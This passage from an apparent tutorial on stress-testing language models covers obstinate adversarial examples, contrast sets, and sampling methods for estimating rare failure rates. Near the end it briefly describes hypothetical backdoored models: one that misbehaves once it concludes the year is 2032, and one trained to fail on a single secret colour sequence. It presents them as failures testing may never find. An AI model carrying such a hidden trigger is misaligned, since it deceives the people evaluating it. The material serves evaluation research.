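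A full test would also have made the letter counts easier to interpret. If failures with A and S are common in the results of a gradient search, the model may be worse at those letters, or the search may reach those nouns more easily than others. Testing every noun would give the share that fail for each letter, with no search to distort the comparison. Exhaustive testing would probably have been enough to find the failures, and the study of head 10.10 could have started from them just as well.

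Gradient search would be easier to justify if all three nouns could change, because a list of 1,000 nouns would give a billion combinations. Even then, a tester should first compare it with random sampling.

### Swaps that should change the answer but don't

So far the search has looked for a harmless change that produces a wrong answer. The opposite failure is a change that alters the right answer while the model repeats its old one. Researchers call such an input an obstinate adversarial example. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, define it for a model f that answers the original input x correctly. The altered input x′ must come from an allowed set, and:

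f(x′) = f(x), but a(x′) ≠ a(x)

Again, a is the right answer. They built the allowed set from antonyms and replaced one word per sentence. This is also a kind of word list, but it doesn't guarantee the second condition, because an antonym may leave the right answer unchanged, depending on the task. They acknowledge this, and chose two tasks where it seemed least likely.

Wang, Shi and Zhang (2023), in *Gradient-Based Word Substitution for Obstinate Adversarial Examples Generation in Language Models*, searched the whole vocabulary instead of using the list. Their method picks the word that matters most to the model's answer and adds random noise to its one-hot vector. Gradient steps then adjust the noise until the model gives its original answer again, and the largest entry in the vector determines the new word. A filter removes WordNet synonyms and uses GPT-2 to check whether the original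 and changed sentences are similar. The method has ten attempts at each text and counts as successful if any of them works.

| Task | Success with antonyms | Success with the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | 50.1% | 97.5% |
| Judging whether two sentences mean the same | 0.6% | 95.8% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 24.1% | 95.1% |
| Answering questions about a paragraph | 5.2% | 89.3% |
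| Finding the picture for a caption | 3.6% | 100% |

These rates overstate the number of real errors because the filter checks whether the sentence has changed, not whether the correct label has. In one of the paper's examples, "An Asian man is surfing" becomes "An pi man is surfing". The sentence it is paired with describes a man aiming a gun at high altitude, so "contradiction" is still the correct label. Wang, Shi and Zhang mention this problem themselves.

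Other examples no longer have a clear answer. "The women are doing yoga" becomes "The women are doing burg", and "Who sculpted Chopin's tombstone?" becomes "Who volunteered Chopin's tombstone?" The question-answering model still answers with the sculptor's name, Clésinger. A person who took the strange word for a mistake might do the same. Replacing "yoga" with "burg" left the answer unchanged in 162 of 231 sentence pairs, but the model may have ignored the unknown word rather than confused it with "yoga". When the researchers tried some of their substitutions on ChatGPT, it sometimes gave the better response that it couldn't understand the question.

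Restricting the search to a list of sports would help here too. Every swap would give a readable sentence, and the tester would only have to check that no two sports on the list overlap. For example, if one sentence describes a yoga class, "The women are doing judo" is ordinary English and clearly false.

For colours, the tester can reverse the score so that it rewards the old answer over the new one. This probably won't find much in the box prompt, because changing the blue cup to white removes "blue" from the text. A box with a yellow banana would be a better test. If the tester changes "yellow" to "purple" and the model still answers "yellow", it is relying on the usual colour of bananas instead of the description.

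Models that answer questions about pictures have made errors of this kind. Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, studied a network that correctly answered "very" when asked how symmetrical the white bricks on a building were. It gave the same answer when they replaced "symmetrical" with "spherical".

They found such words with integrated gradients, a method that measures how much each word contributes to an answer. It moves in a straight line from an empty question to the real one, averages the gradients along the way, and multiplies each average by the change in the corresponding input number. The contributions add up to the total change in the answer's probability. Because the method averages over the whole path, it can detect a word's influence even when the model is so confident on the real question that the gradient there is nearly zero.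 A tester could use it to choose slots, since a word that ought to matter but contributes little is a good place to look for obstinate examples.

The network relied on few words. It kept more than half of its accuracy when "color" was the only word left in any question, and about 44% when the questions were empty. Mudrakarta and colleagues also replaced the subject of each question with nouns that usually contributed little, such as "childhood", "copyrights" and "tweet". Of the questions that the network had answered correctly, 75.6% got the same answer afterwards. This is evidence that its answers often didn't depend on the subject. However, many of the new questions, such as "What colour is the childhood?", have no right answer, and the network had to pick one of 3,000 stored answers.

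### Contrast sets with computed answers

*Automatic Generation of Contrast Sets from Scene Graphs* (Bitton, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that avoids that problem by working out the correct answer again after each swap. A contrast set is a group of test questions that differ in one small detail and have different correct answers. The method uses pictures that have a scene graph, which is a record of the objects in the picture, their attributes and their positions. If the record shows a fence near a puddle but no wall, the program can change "Is there a fence near the puddle?" to "Is there a wall near the puddle?" and change the answer from yes to no. It discards any question whose answer can't be worked out from the record.

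The program covered about 29,000 questions without any gradient. Two leading models of the time, MAC and LXMERT, did worse on the new questions:

| Original and changed question | MAC | LXMERT |
|---|---|---|
| "What color is the cat?" to "the jacket?" | 49% to 49% | 69% to 62% |
| "Are there any cats near the boat?" to "any bush" | 85% to 66% | 98% to 79% |
| "Is the boy to the right of the man?" to "to the left" | 71% to 38% | 93% to 55% |
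| All six question types | 65% to 52% | 84% to 67% |

The left–right questions have only two possible answers, so 38% is worse than guessing. MAC evidently often kept its old answer when changing a single word had reversed the correct answer. The drop was smallest for the colour questions, which Bitton and colleagues suggest may be because the models weren't very good at them to begin with.

People also did slightly worse on the new questions, answering 72.3% correctly compared with 76.6% of the originals. Most of that difference came from errors in the scene graphs used to recompute the answers, such as leaving out an object that was in the picture. The box prompt doesn't have this problem because its text is the complete record.

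Testing several variants of a question also lets a tester measure how often the model gets all of them right, which is stricter than accuracy. When Bitton and colleagues used up to five changed questions per original, LXMERT's accuracy on them was 67%, about the same as with one. But the share of sets in which it got every question right, including the original, fell from 63.4% to 46.1%. For the box prompt, a tester could count how many cup colours the model gets right with every combination of pen and key.

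### What a list of colours misses

Some colour names aren't single tokens. A model may split "turquoise" into pieces, and "navy blue" is two words. Such names change the length of the prompt, so the ordinary estimate can't rank them against one-token names. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) checked 261 English nouns. Between 182 and 258 were single tokens, depending on the model, but only about 168 were single tokens for every model. A tester who wants to compare models on the same list may have to drop about a third of it. García-Carrasco and colleagues' search was also limited to single tokens.

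An exhaustive test can still include longer names, because it runs the model on each name instead of estimating the effect. The tester has to score the whole name as an answer by multiplying the probabilities of its pieces. Comparing only the first pieces could confuse "navy blue" with any other answer that starts with "navy".

Even the eleven basic names need some care. "Orange" is also a fruit, as in "What colour is the orange?" In the box template it clearly describes an object, but the article before it has to change from "a" to "an". If the model makes an error there, the tester should check that a wrong article didn't cause it. "A red pen" may mean a pen with red ink, which would matter if the question asked about the pen. When marking answers, the tester also has to accept "gray" for "grey" and decide in advance whether "light blue" counts as "blue".

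SemAttack uses context to choose candidates for words with more than one meaning. For "experienced" as a verb, the candidates include "saw" and "encountered", and for the adjective they include "skilled" and "trained". For a single template, a person can check for double meanings in a minute by reading the sentence with each word in each slot.

Some combinations will be valid but unusual. If the text describes a purple banana, a model that calls it yellow has made an error. But people rarely ask about purple bananas, and a model that fails only on them may be reliable in ordinary use. A tester interested in everyday errors could remove odd pairs from the list beforehand or report them separately. Even then, finding an error among the remaining prompts does not show how often errors occur.

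The largest limitation is that the search can't find anything outside its template. Mudrakarta and colleagues lowered their network's accuracy from 61.1% to 35.5% by putting "in not a lot of words" in front of each question. The questions were still valid, but a search limited to colour names couldn't have found that phrase. A doubled space or the word "scarlet" could also cause an error that doesn't occur with any of the 1,331 prompts.

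A restriction can also leave the search with too few useful words. In the image-generator study, when the researchers allowed only tokens for plain keyboard characters, the search could remove things from a picture, such as the flower under a bee, but it failed to replace the flower with a leaf. This is probably because such tokens can disturb the prompt but can't add new information. Colour names may likewise be too weak to mislead a good model about a cup. The tester can then add a second category, such as the objects in the box, as long as the template still states the cup's colour and there is only one cup. With eleven objects to choose from for the pen and another eleven for the key, the number of prompts rises from 1,331 to 161,051, which is still few enough to try them all.

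## Estimating how often a rare output occurs within a restricted set

Suppose a search finds a combination of colours that makes a model call the blue cup red. This could be the only such combination in the template or one of a million. The search's success rate doesn't show which, because the search is designed to find failures and so finds them far more often than random sampling would. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) makes this point about GCG and other methods that look for individual failures.

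A failure rate is defined only for a given distribution, which assigns a probability to each input. For a colour template, the simplest distribution makes all eleven colours equally likely in every slot, so the failure rate is the share of prompts on which the model fails. Since "red" is correct when the cup is red, the examples below keep the cup blue and change only the colours of the other objects.

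Estimating the rate by random sampling takes about 100 failures to get the standard error down to a tenth of the rate. If one prompt in ten million fails, that means about a billion runs. Eight slots give only 214 million prompts, so running them all is quicker and gives the exact rate. Ten slots give 26 billion, which would take about eight years at 100 prompts per second, so a more efficient sampling method becomes worthwhile.

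### Sampling where failures are likely

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, in which failures are more common, and then corrects for the change. Let P(x) be the original probability of input x, Q(x) its probability under the new distribution, and F(x) a marker that is 1 if the model fails on x and 0 otherwise. Then:

failure rate = average of F(x) × P(x)/Q(x), over inputs drawn from Q

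Each sample has weight P(x)/Q(x), so an input that Q draws five times as often as P does counts for a fifth as much. The weighted average is correct in expectation for any Q that gives some probability to every input on which the model can fail, but with a good Q it gets close to the true rate in far fewer samples.

The ideal Q would draw only failing inputs, in their original proportions. Every weight would then equal the failure rate, so a single sample would be enough. Practical methods approximate this Q because building it exactly requires already knowing the failure rate.

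### Shifting the probabilities with the gradient

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used the gradient to choose Q. Their simpler method is Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling, or ITGIS. For word v in slot i, it sets

Qᵢ(v) ∝ Pᵢ(v) × exp(sᵢ(v)/T)

where ∝ means that the values in each slot are then scaled to add up to 1. The score sᵢ(v) is the one-hot gradient of the target's raw score for that word and slot, averaged over inputs drawn from Q. T is a temperature. The definition is circular, since the scores depend on Q and Q depends on the scores, so the method has to refine the two together.

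Like GBDA, ITGIS keeps a table of word probabilities for each slot, but it computes gradients on real words drawn from the table instead of on blends of words. It also stays within a category restriction automatically, because a word outside the list, such as "pen", has an original probability of zero, and multiplying that probability by any factor leaves it at zero.

Suppose a slot can hold any of eleven colours, each with probability 1/11, or about 0.091. The temperature is 1, and "red" has a score of 2 while the other colours have a score of 0. Since exp(2) is about 7.39, the probability of sampling "red" rises to 7.39/17.39, or about 0.425, and that of each other colour falls to about 0.058. Each "red" sample therefore gets a weight of 0.091/0.425, or about 0.214. If the model fails only when the slot holds "red", 1,000 samples will include about 425 failures, and 425 × 0.214 / 1,000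 recovers the true failure rate of about 0.091. This takes about a seventh as many samples as drawing the colours evenly would for the same precision.

The reduction in the number of draws needed multiplies across slots. Suppose there are eight objects besides the cup and the model fails only when all eight are red. Random sampling produces this prompt once in 214 million draws. With the same scores in every slot, ITGIS produces it about once in 940.

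When the gradient is wrong, the same multiplication makes failures harder to find. If the model had failed only when all eight objects were pink, ITGIS would generate that prompt 39 times less often than random sampling does.

A lower temperature makes Q follow the scores more closely, which isn't always an advantage:

| Temperature | Probability of "red" | Weight of a "red" sample | Weight of any other colour |
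|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.142 | 0.64 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 0.425 | 0.21 | 1.58 |
| 0.25 | 0.997 | 0.09 | 272 |

Suppose a pink key also causes an error, so the true rate is 2/11, or 0.18. At a temperature of 0.25, a run of 100 samples has a 97% chance of never drawing "pink", and the estimate is then usually about 0.09, half the true rate. If "pink" does come up once, its weight of 272 pushes the estimate to about 2.8, which is impossible for a probability. The estimates are correct on average, but a tester who makes only one will probably underestimate the rate.

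One precaution is to draw a fixed share of the samples from the original distribution. If that share is a tenth, no weight can exceed 10, and "pink" comes up about once in 106 samples.

### When words matter together

ITGIS chooses the word in each slot independently, so it does badly when a failure depends on a relation between slots. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a summary of Wu and Hilton's work, gives the example of an output that becomes likely only when the last two tokens are the same. In the box prompt, the model might go wrong whenever the pen and the key share a colour. No colour is then better than any other on its own, so ITGIS either leaves the probabilities even or settles on one matching pair and neglects the other ten.

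Wu and Hilton's second method, Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS), scores the whole input:

Q(x) ∝ P(x) × exp(z(x)/T)

Here z(x) is the target's raw score on input x. Suppose a matching pair raises that score by 3 and nothing else affects it. Matching pairs make up 9% of all pairs, but at a temperature of 1, Q assigns them 67% of the probability, split evenly among the eleven colours.

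This Q doesn't split into separate tables for each slot, so the method can't simply draw from it. It takes a random walk through the inputs instead:

1. Pick a slot at random and compute the gradient there.
2. Draw a replacement word, favouring words with a high gradient.
3. Accept the new input x′ with probability min(1, [Q(x′) × R(x′→x)] / [Q(x) × R(x→x′)]), where R is the chance of proposing that move. Otherwise stay at x.

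Wu and Hilton adapted the proposals from GCG, but their walk decides each move by chance instead of taking the best of many tested swaps. If a move and its reverse are equally likely to be proposed, the walk accepts a fall of 3 in the score about 5% of the time. With this rule, the walk visits each input in proportion to Q in the long run, which reweighting requires. The rule uses only ratios of Q, so the tester also has to estimate the total that makes Q add up to 1.

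### Extrapolating from the model's activations

Both samplers return zero if they never draw an input that produces the target output. Wu and Hilton compared them with methods that can estimate the probability without finding such an input. These methods run the model on ordinary random inputs, record its activations (the numbers inside it) or its raw scores, and estimate how often such values would be extreme enough to produce the target.

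The simplest version records how far the target's raw score falls short of the highest score and fits a bell curve to the shortfalls. If the average shortfall is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, the target has the highest score only when the shortfall drops to zero, five standard deviations below the average. Under the fitted curve, this happens about three times in ten million. Hilton (2025), in a talk called *Low probability estimation*, explained that a bell curve fitted to the bulk of the data describes the extremes poorly.

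Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) makes a weaker assumption. It takes the vector just before the model computes its raw scores and splits it into two parts, one along a chosen direction and one containing the rest. It then combines the first part of each sample with the second part of every sample, including its own. For example, if the parts were plain numbers and the target output needed a total of at least 10, two samples with parts (6, 1) and (2, 5) would both fall short at 7. Combining the 6 with the 5 gives 11, so one of the four combinations succeeds and the estimated probability is 1/4.

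With 65,536 samples there are 4.3 billion combinations, and sorting avoids checking them one by one. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently. If a large first part never occurs with a large second part, the estimate is too high.

### The test on small models

Wu and Hilton tested the methods on models with one, two and four layers. They defined a failure as the model's most likely next token being a particular target, such as "tree". They used eight input distributions, each of which drew the token at every position independently. These included hexadecimal digits, tokens from Python code ending in a colon, "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capitals and punctuation, and random English words.

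For each distribution, they picked 256 targets with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They established the true probabilities with 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random samples, but allowed each method only about as much computation as 2¹⁶ (65,536) model runs. With that budget, random sampling would produce even the most common targets less than once each on average.

Both importance samplers beat QLD, and QLD beat the bell curve, which was barely better than giving the same answer for every target. ITGIS did better than MHIS on the smaller models and worse on the larger ones. The Alignment Research Center suggests this is because straight lines approximate larger models less well, and larger models depend more on how tokens interact. Results varied a fair amount between distributions. The center had hoped that methods based on activations would do better, and a reply from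 its side in *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper* called this a negative result for its agenda.

But the ranking depended on how Wu and Hilton scored the estimates. They measured error as t/e − ln(t/e) − 1, where t is the true probability and e is the estimate. An estimate ten times too high gives an error of 1.4, one ten times too low gives 6.7, and an estimate of zero gives an infinite error. Because the methods often returned zero, Wu and Hilton first passed all the estimates through a fitted curve that could turn zeros into small positive numbers. Parulekar and Liu object to this step because fitting the curve requires the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't have.

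Parulekar and Liu ran the comparison again without the curve, using a measure that gives zero a large but finite cost. They also fixed a bug that had made QLD look worse than it was. These are the losses on the four-layer model when overestimates and underestimates cost about the same (lower is better):

| Inputs | ITGIS | MHIS | QLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hexadecimal digits | 1,520 | 309 | 46 |
| Python tokens ending in a colon | 768 | 152 | 34 |
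| Capitals after "screamed:" | 610 | 206 | 57 |
| Random English words | 328 | 306 | 19 |
| Average of all eight distributions | 707 | 380 | 47 |

QLD beat both samplers in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and distribution. As before, ITGIS did better than the other sampler on the one-layer model (225 against 456) and worse on the four-layer model.

The size of the gap depends on the penalty assigned to an estimate of zero, so the large losses mostly reflect how often the samplers produced no examples of the target. QLD never estimates zero, but it overestimates, especially for the rarest targets. The ground-truth values for those targets are also uncertain, since 4.3 billion samples contain only about four cases of a one-in-a-billion event, giving a standard error of about 48%.

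The second comparison is closer to practice, because testers don't have the true values. They should therefore treat an estimate of zero from a gradient-guided sampler as a failed search. Random sampling is more informative when it finds nothing. If a million random prompts produce no failures, the failure rate is very unlikely to be above about one in 200,000. A sampler that draws a tenth of its inputs from the original distribution gives a weaker version of this guarantee, because only that tenth counts toward it.

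### Working up to a failure in stages

Another approach breaks one rare event into several common ones. For the colours, a tester could draw 1,000 random prompts and keep the 100 on which the model comes closest to a wrong answer. The tester then builds a new set of 1,000 by changing a few colours at a time in the kept prompts, rejecting any change that leaves the model further from a wrong answer than it was on any of the 100. Each round multiplies the probability by a tenth. If 200 of the 1,000 prompts cause errors after six rounds, the estimated rate is 0.1⁶ × 0.2, or one in five million. This method needs the model's scores but not its gradients.

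Parulekar and Liu apply the idea to internal vectors instead of words. Their method's average losses on the three models were 17, 51 and 28, compared with 67, 54 and 47 for QLD. But it took 300 to 400 times as long per target, and QLD did better when the loss penalized underestimates much more than overestimates.

Methods that work on activations also have a version of the rounding problem, because they can count extreme vectors that no text produces. This could matter a lot in a colour template, because eleven words per slot produce only a small part of what the model can represent. A high estimate might then come from vectors that no combination of colours produces.

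Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use stages to estimate how often a model writes extremely long answers. They study models they can only query, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and make prompts by rounding random vectors to the nearest tokens of a separate open model. As few as 200 queries were enough for an estimate, but the results changed substantially when a different open model supplied the prompts. Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in everyday use, and the same caution applies to a rate over evenly distributed colours.

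### Templates with known answers

The published templates most similar to a colour template are the school mathematics word problems in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026). Their slots take only listed names, nouns and numbers, so that a program can work out the right answer. Each of the nine templates had about 100,000 versions.

Errors clustered around particular values. In one problem template, a juggler has 168 balls, half of them golf balls, and a fraction of the golf balls are blue. When gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, made an error on this template, the fraction was 2/7 about 82% of the time. In the published example, the model multiplied 84 by 2/7 and got 12 instead of 24.

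Kim and colleagues used these clusters to build Q without a gradient. Their method starts with even probabilities, draws a batch of problems and keeps only the ones the model gets wrong. It reweights those problems, moves each slot's probabilities a tenth of the way toward the values in them, and repeats this process ten times. The final estimate uses importance sampling, with some samples drawn evenly as a precaution. The tester can also use the finished table of probabilities to see which values make the model fail.

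In the best case, this took 156 times fewer model runs than random sampling for the same precision. The reduction was usually much smaller, often between two and ten times, and almost disappeared when errors were common or spread out. The estimates could distinguish models that look equally good on ordinary tests. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.025% of problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on 0.033% and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 0.061%.

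A tester could run all 100,000 versions if the model always answered the same way. These models answered with some randomness, so Kim and colleagues used the majority answer from as many as 24 attempts. Sampling would save more runs on templates with more slots.

Their method can't start until a failure turns up by chance, and they left out combinations of model and template with too few failures to measure. The gradient could help here, since ITGIS can shift its probabilities before it finds any failures. None of these studies tested this on a template with known answers.

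Other recent work estimates how often a model's random choices lead to a rare answer when the prompt is fixed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) matched most brute-force estimates with a tenth of the samples. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) saves computation by continuing the partly written answers that look most likely to end in the rare event. The box prompt doesn't need either method, because one run of the model gives the exact probability of a one-word answer.

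### Failures that no sample reaches

Wu and Hilton's experiment sampled tokens independently, which mostly produces unnatural text. This matters less for a colour template, because the sentence still reads well when the tester chooses each colour independently. The models in both this experiment and Parulekar and Liu's follow-up were tiny, so the ranking of the methods may not carry over to current models. Each rare output was also a single token, while many worrying failures involve a long answer or a series of actions.

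Any method that has to find a failing input faces a harder limit, because such an input can be practically impossible to find. The Alignment Research Center's example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a code that is easy to compute. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the hashes as random. Hilton's example is a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. To trigger the failure, a tester would have to fake the evidence convincingly, and a capable model might notice the inconsistencies.

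Something similar could happen with a colour template. Suppose somebody has trained a model to answer "red" for one sequence of ten colours and correctly for all the others. The true rate is one in 26 billion. If the score doesn't change until the last colour is correct, neither the gradient nor the stages can help, and all the samplers will almost certainly return zero.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, use no samples. They calculate the distribution of the numbers in each layer from the weights and the distribution of the inputs. Their method's advantage over random sampling grew as the event became rarer, but they tested it on simple networks with random weights, and nobody has yet shown that it works on a trained language model.
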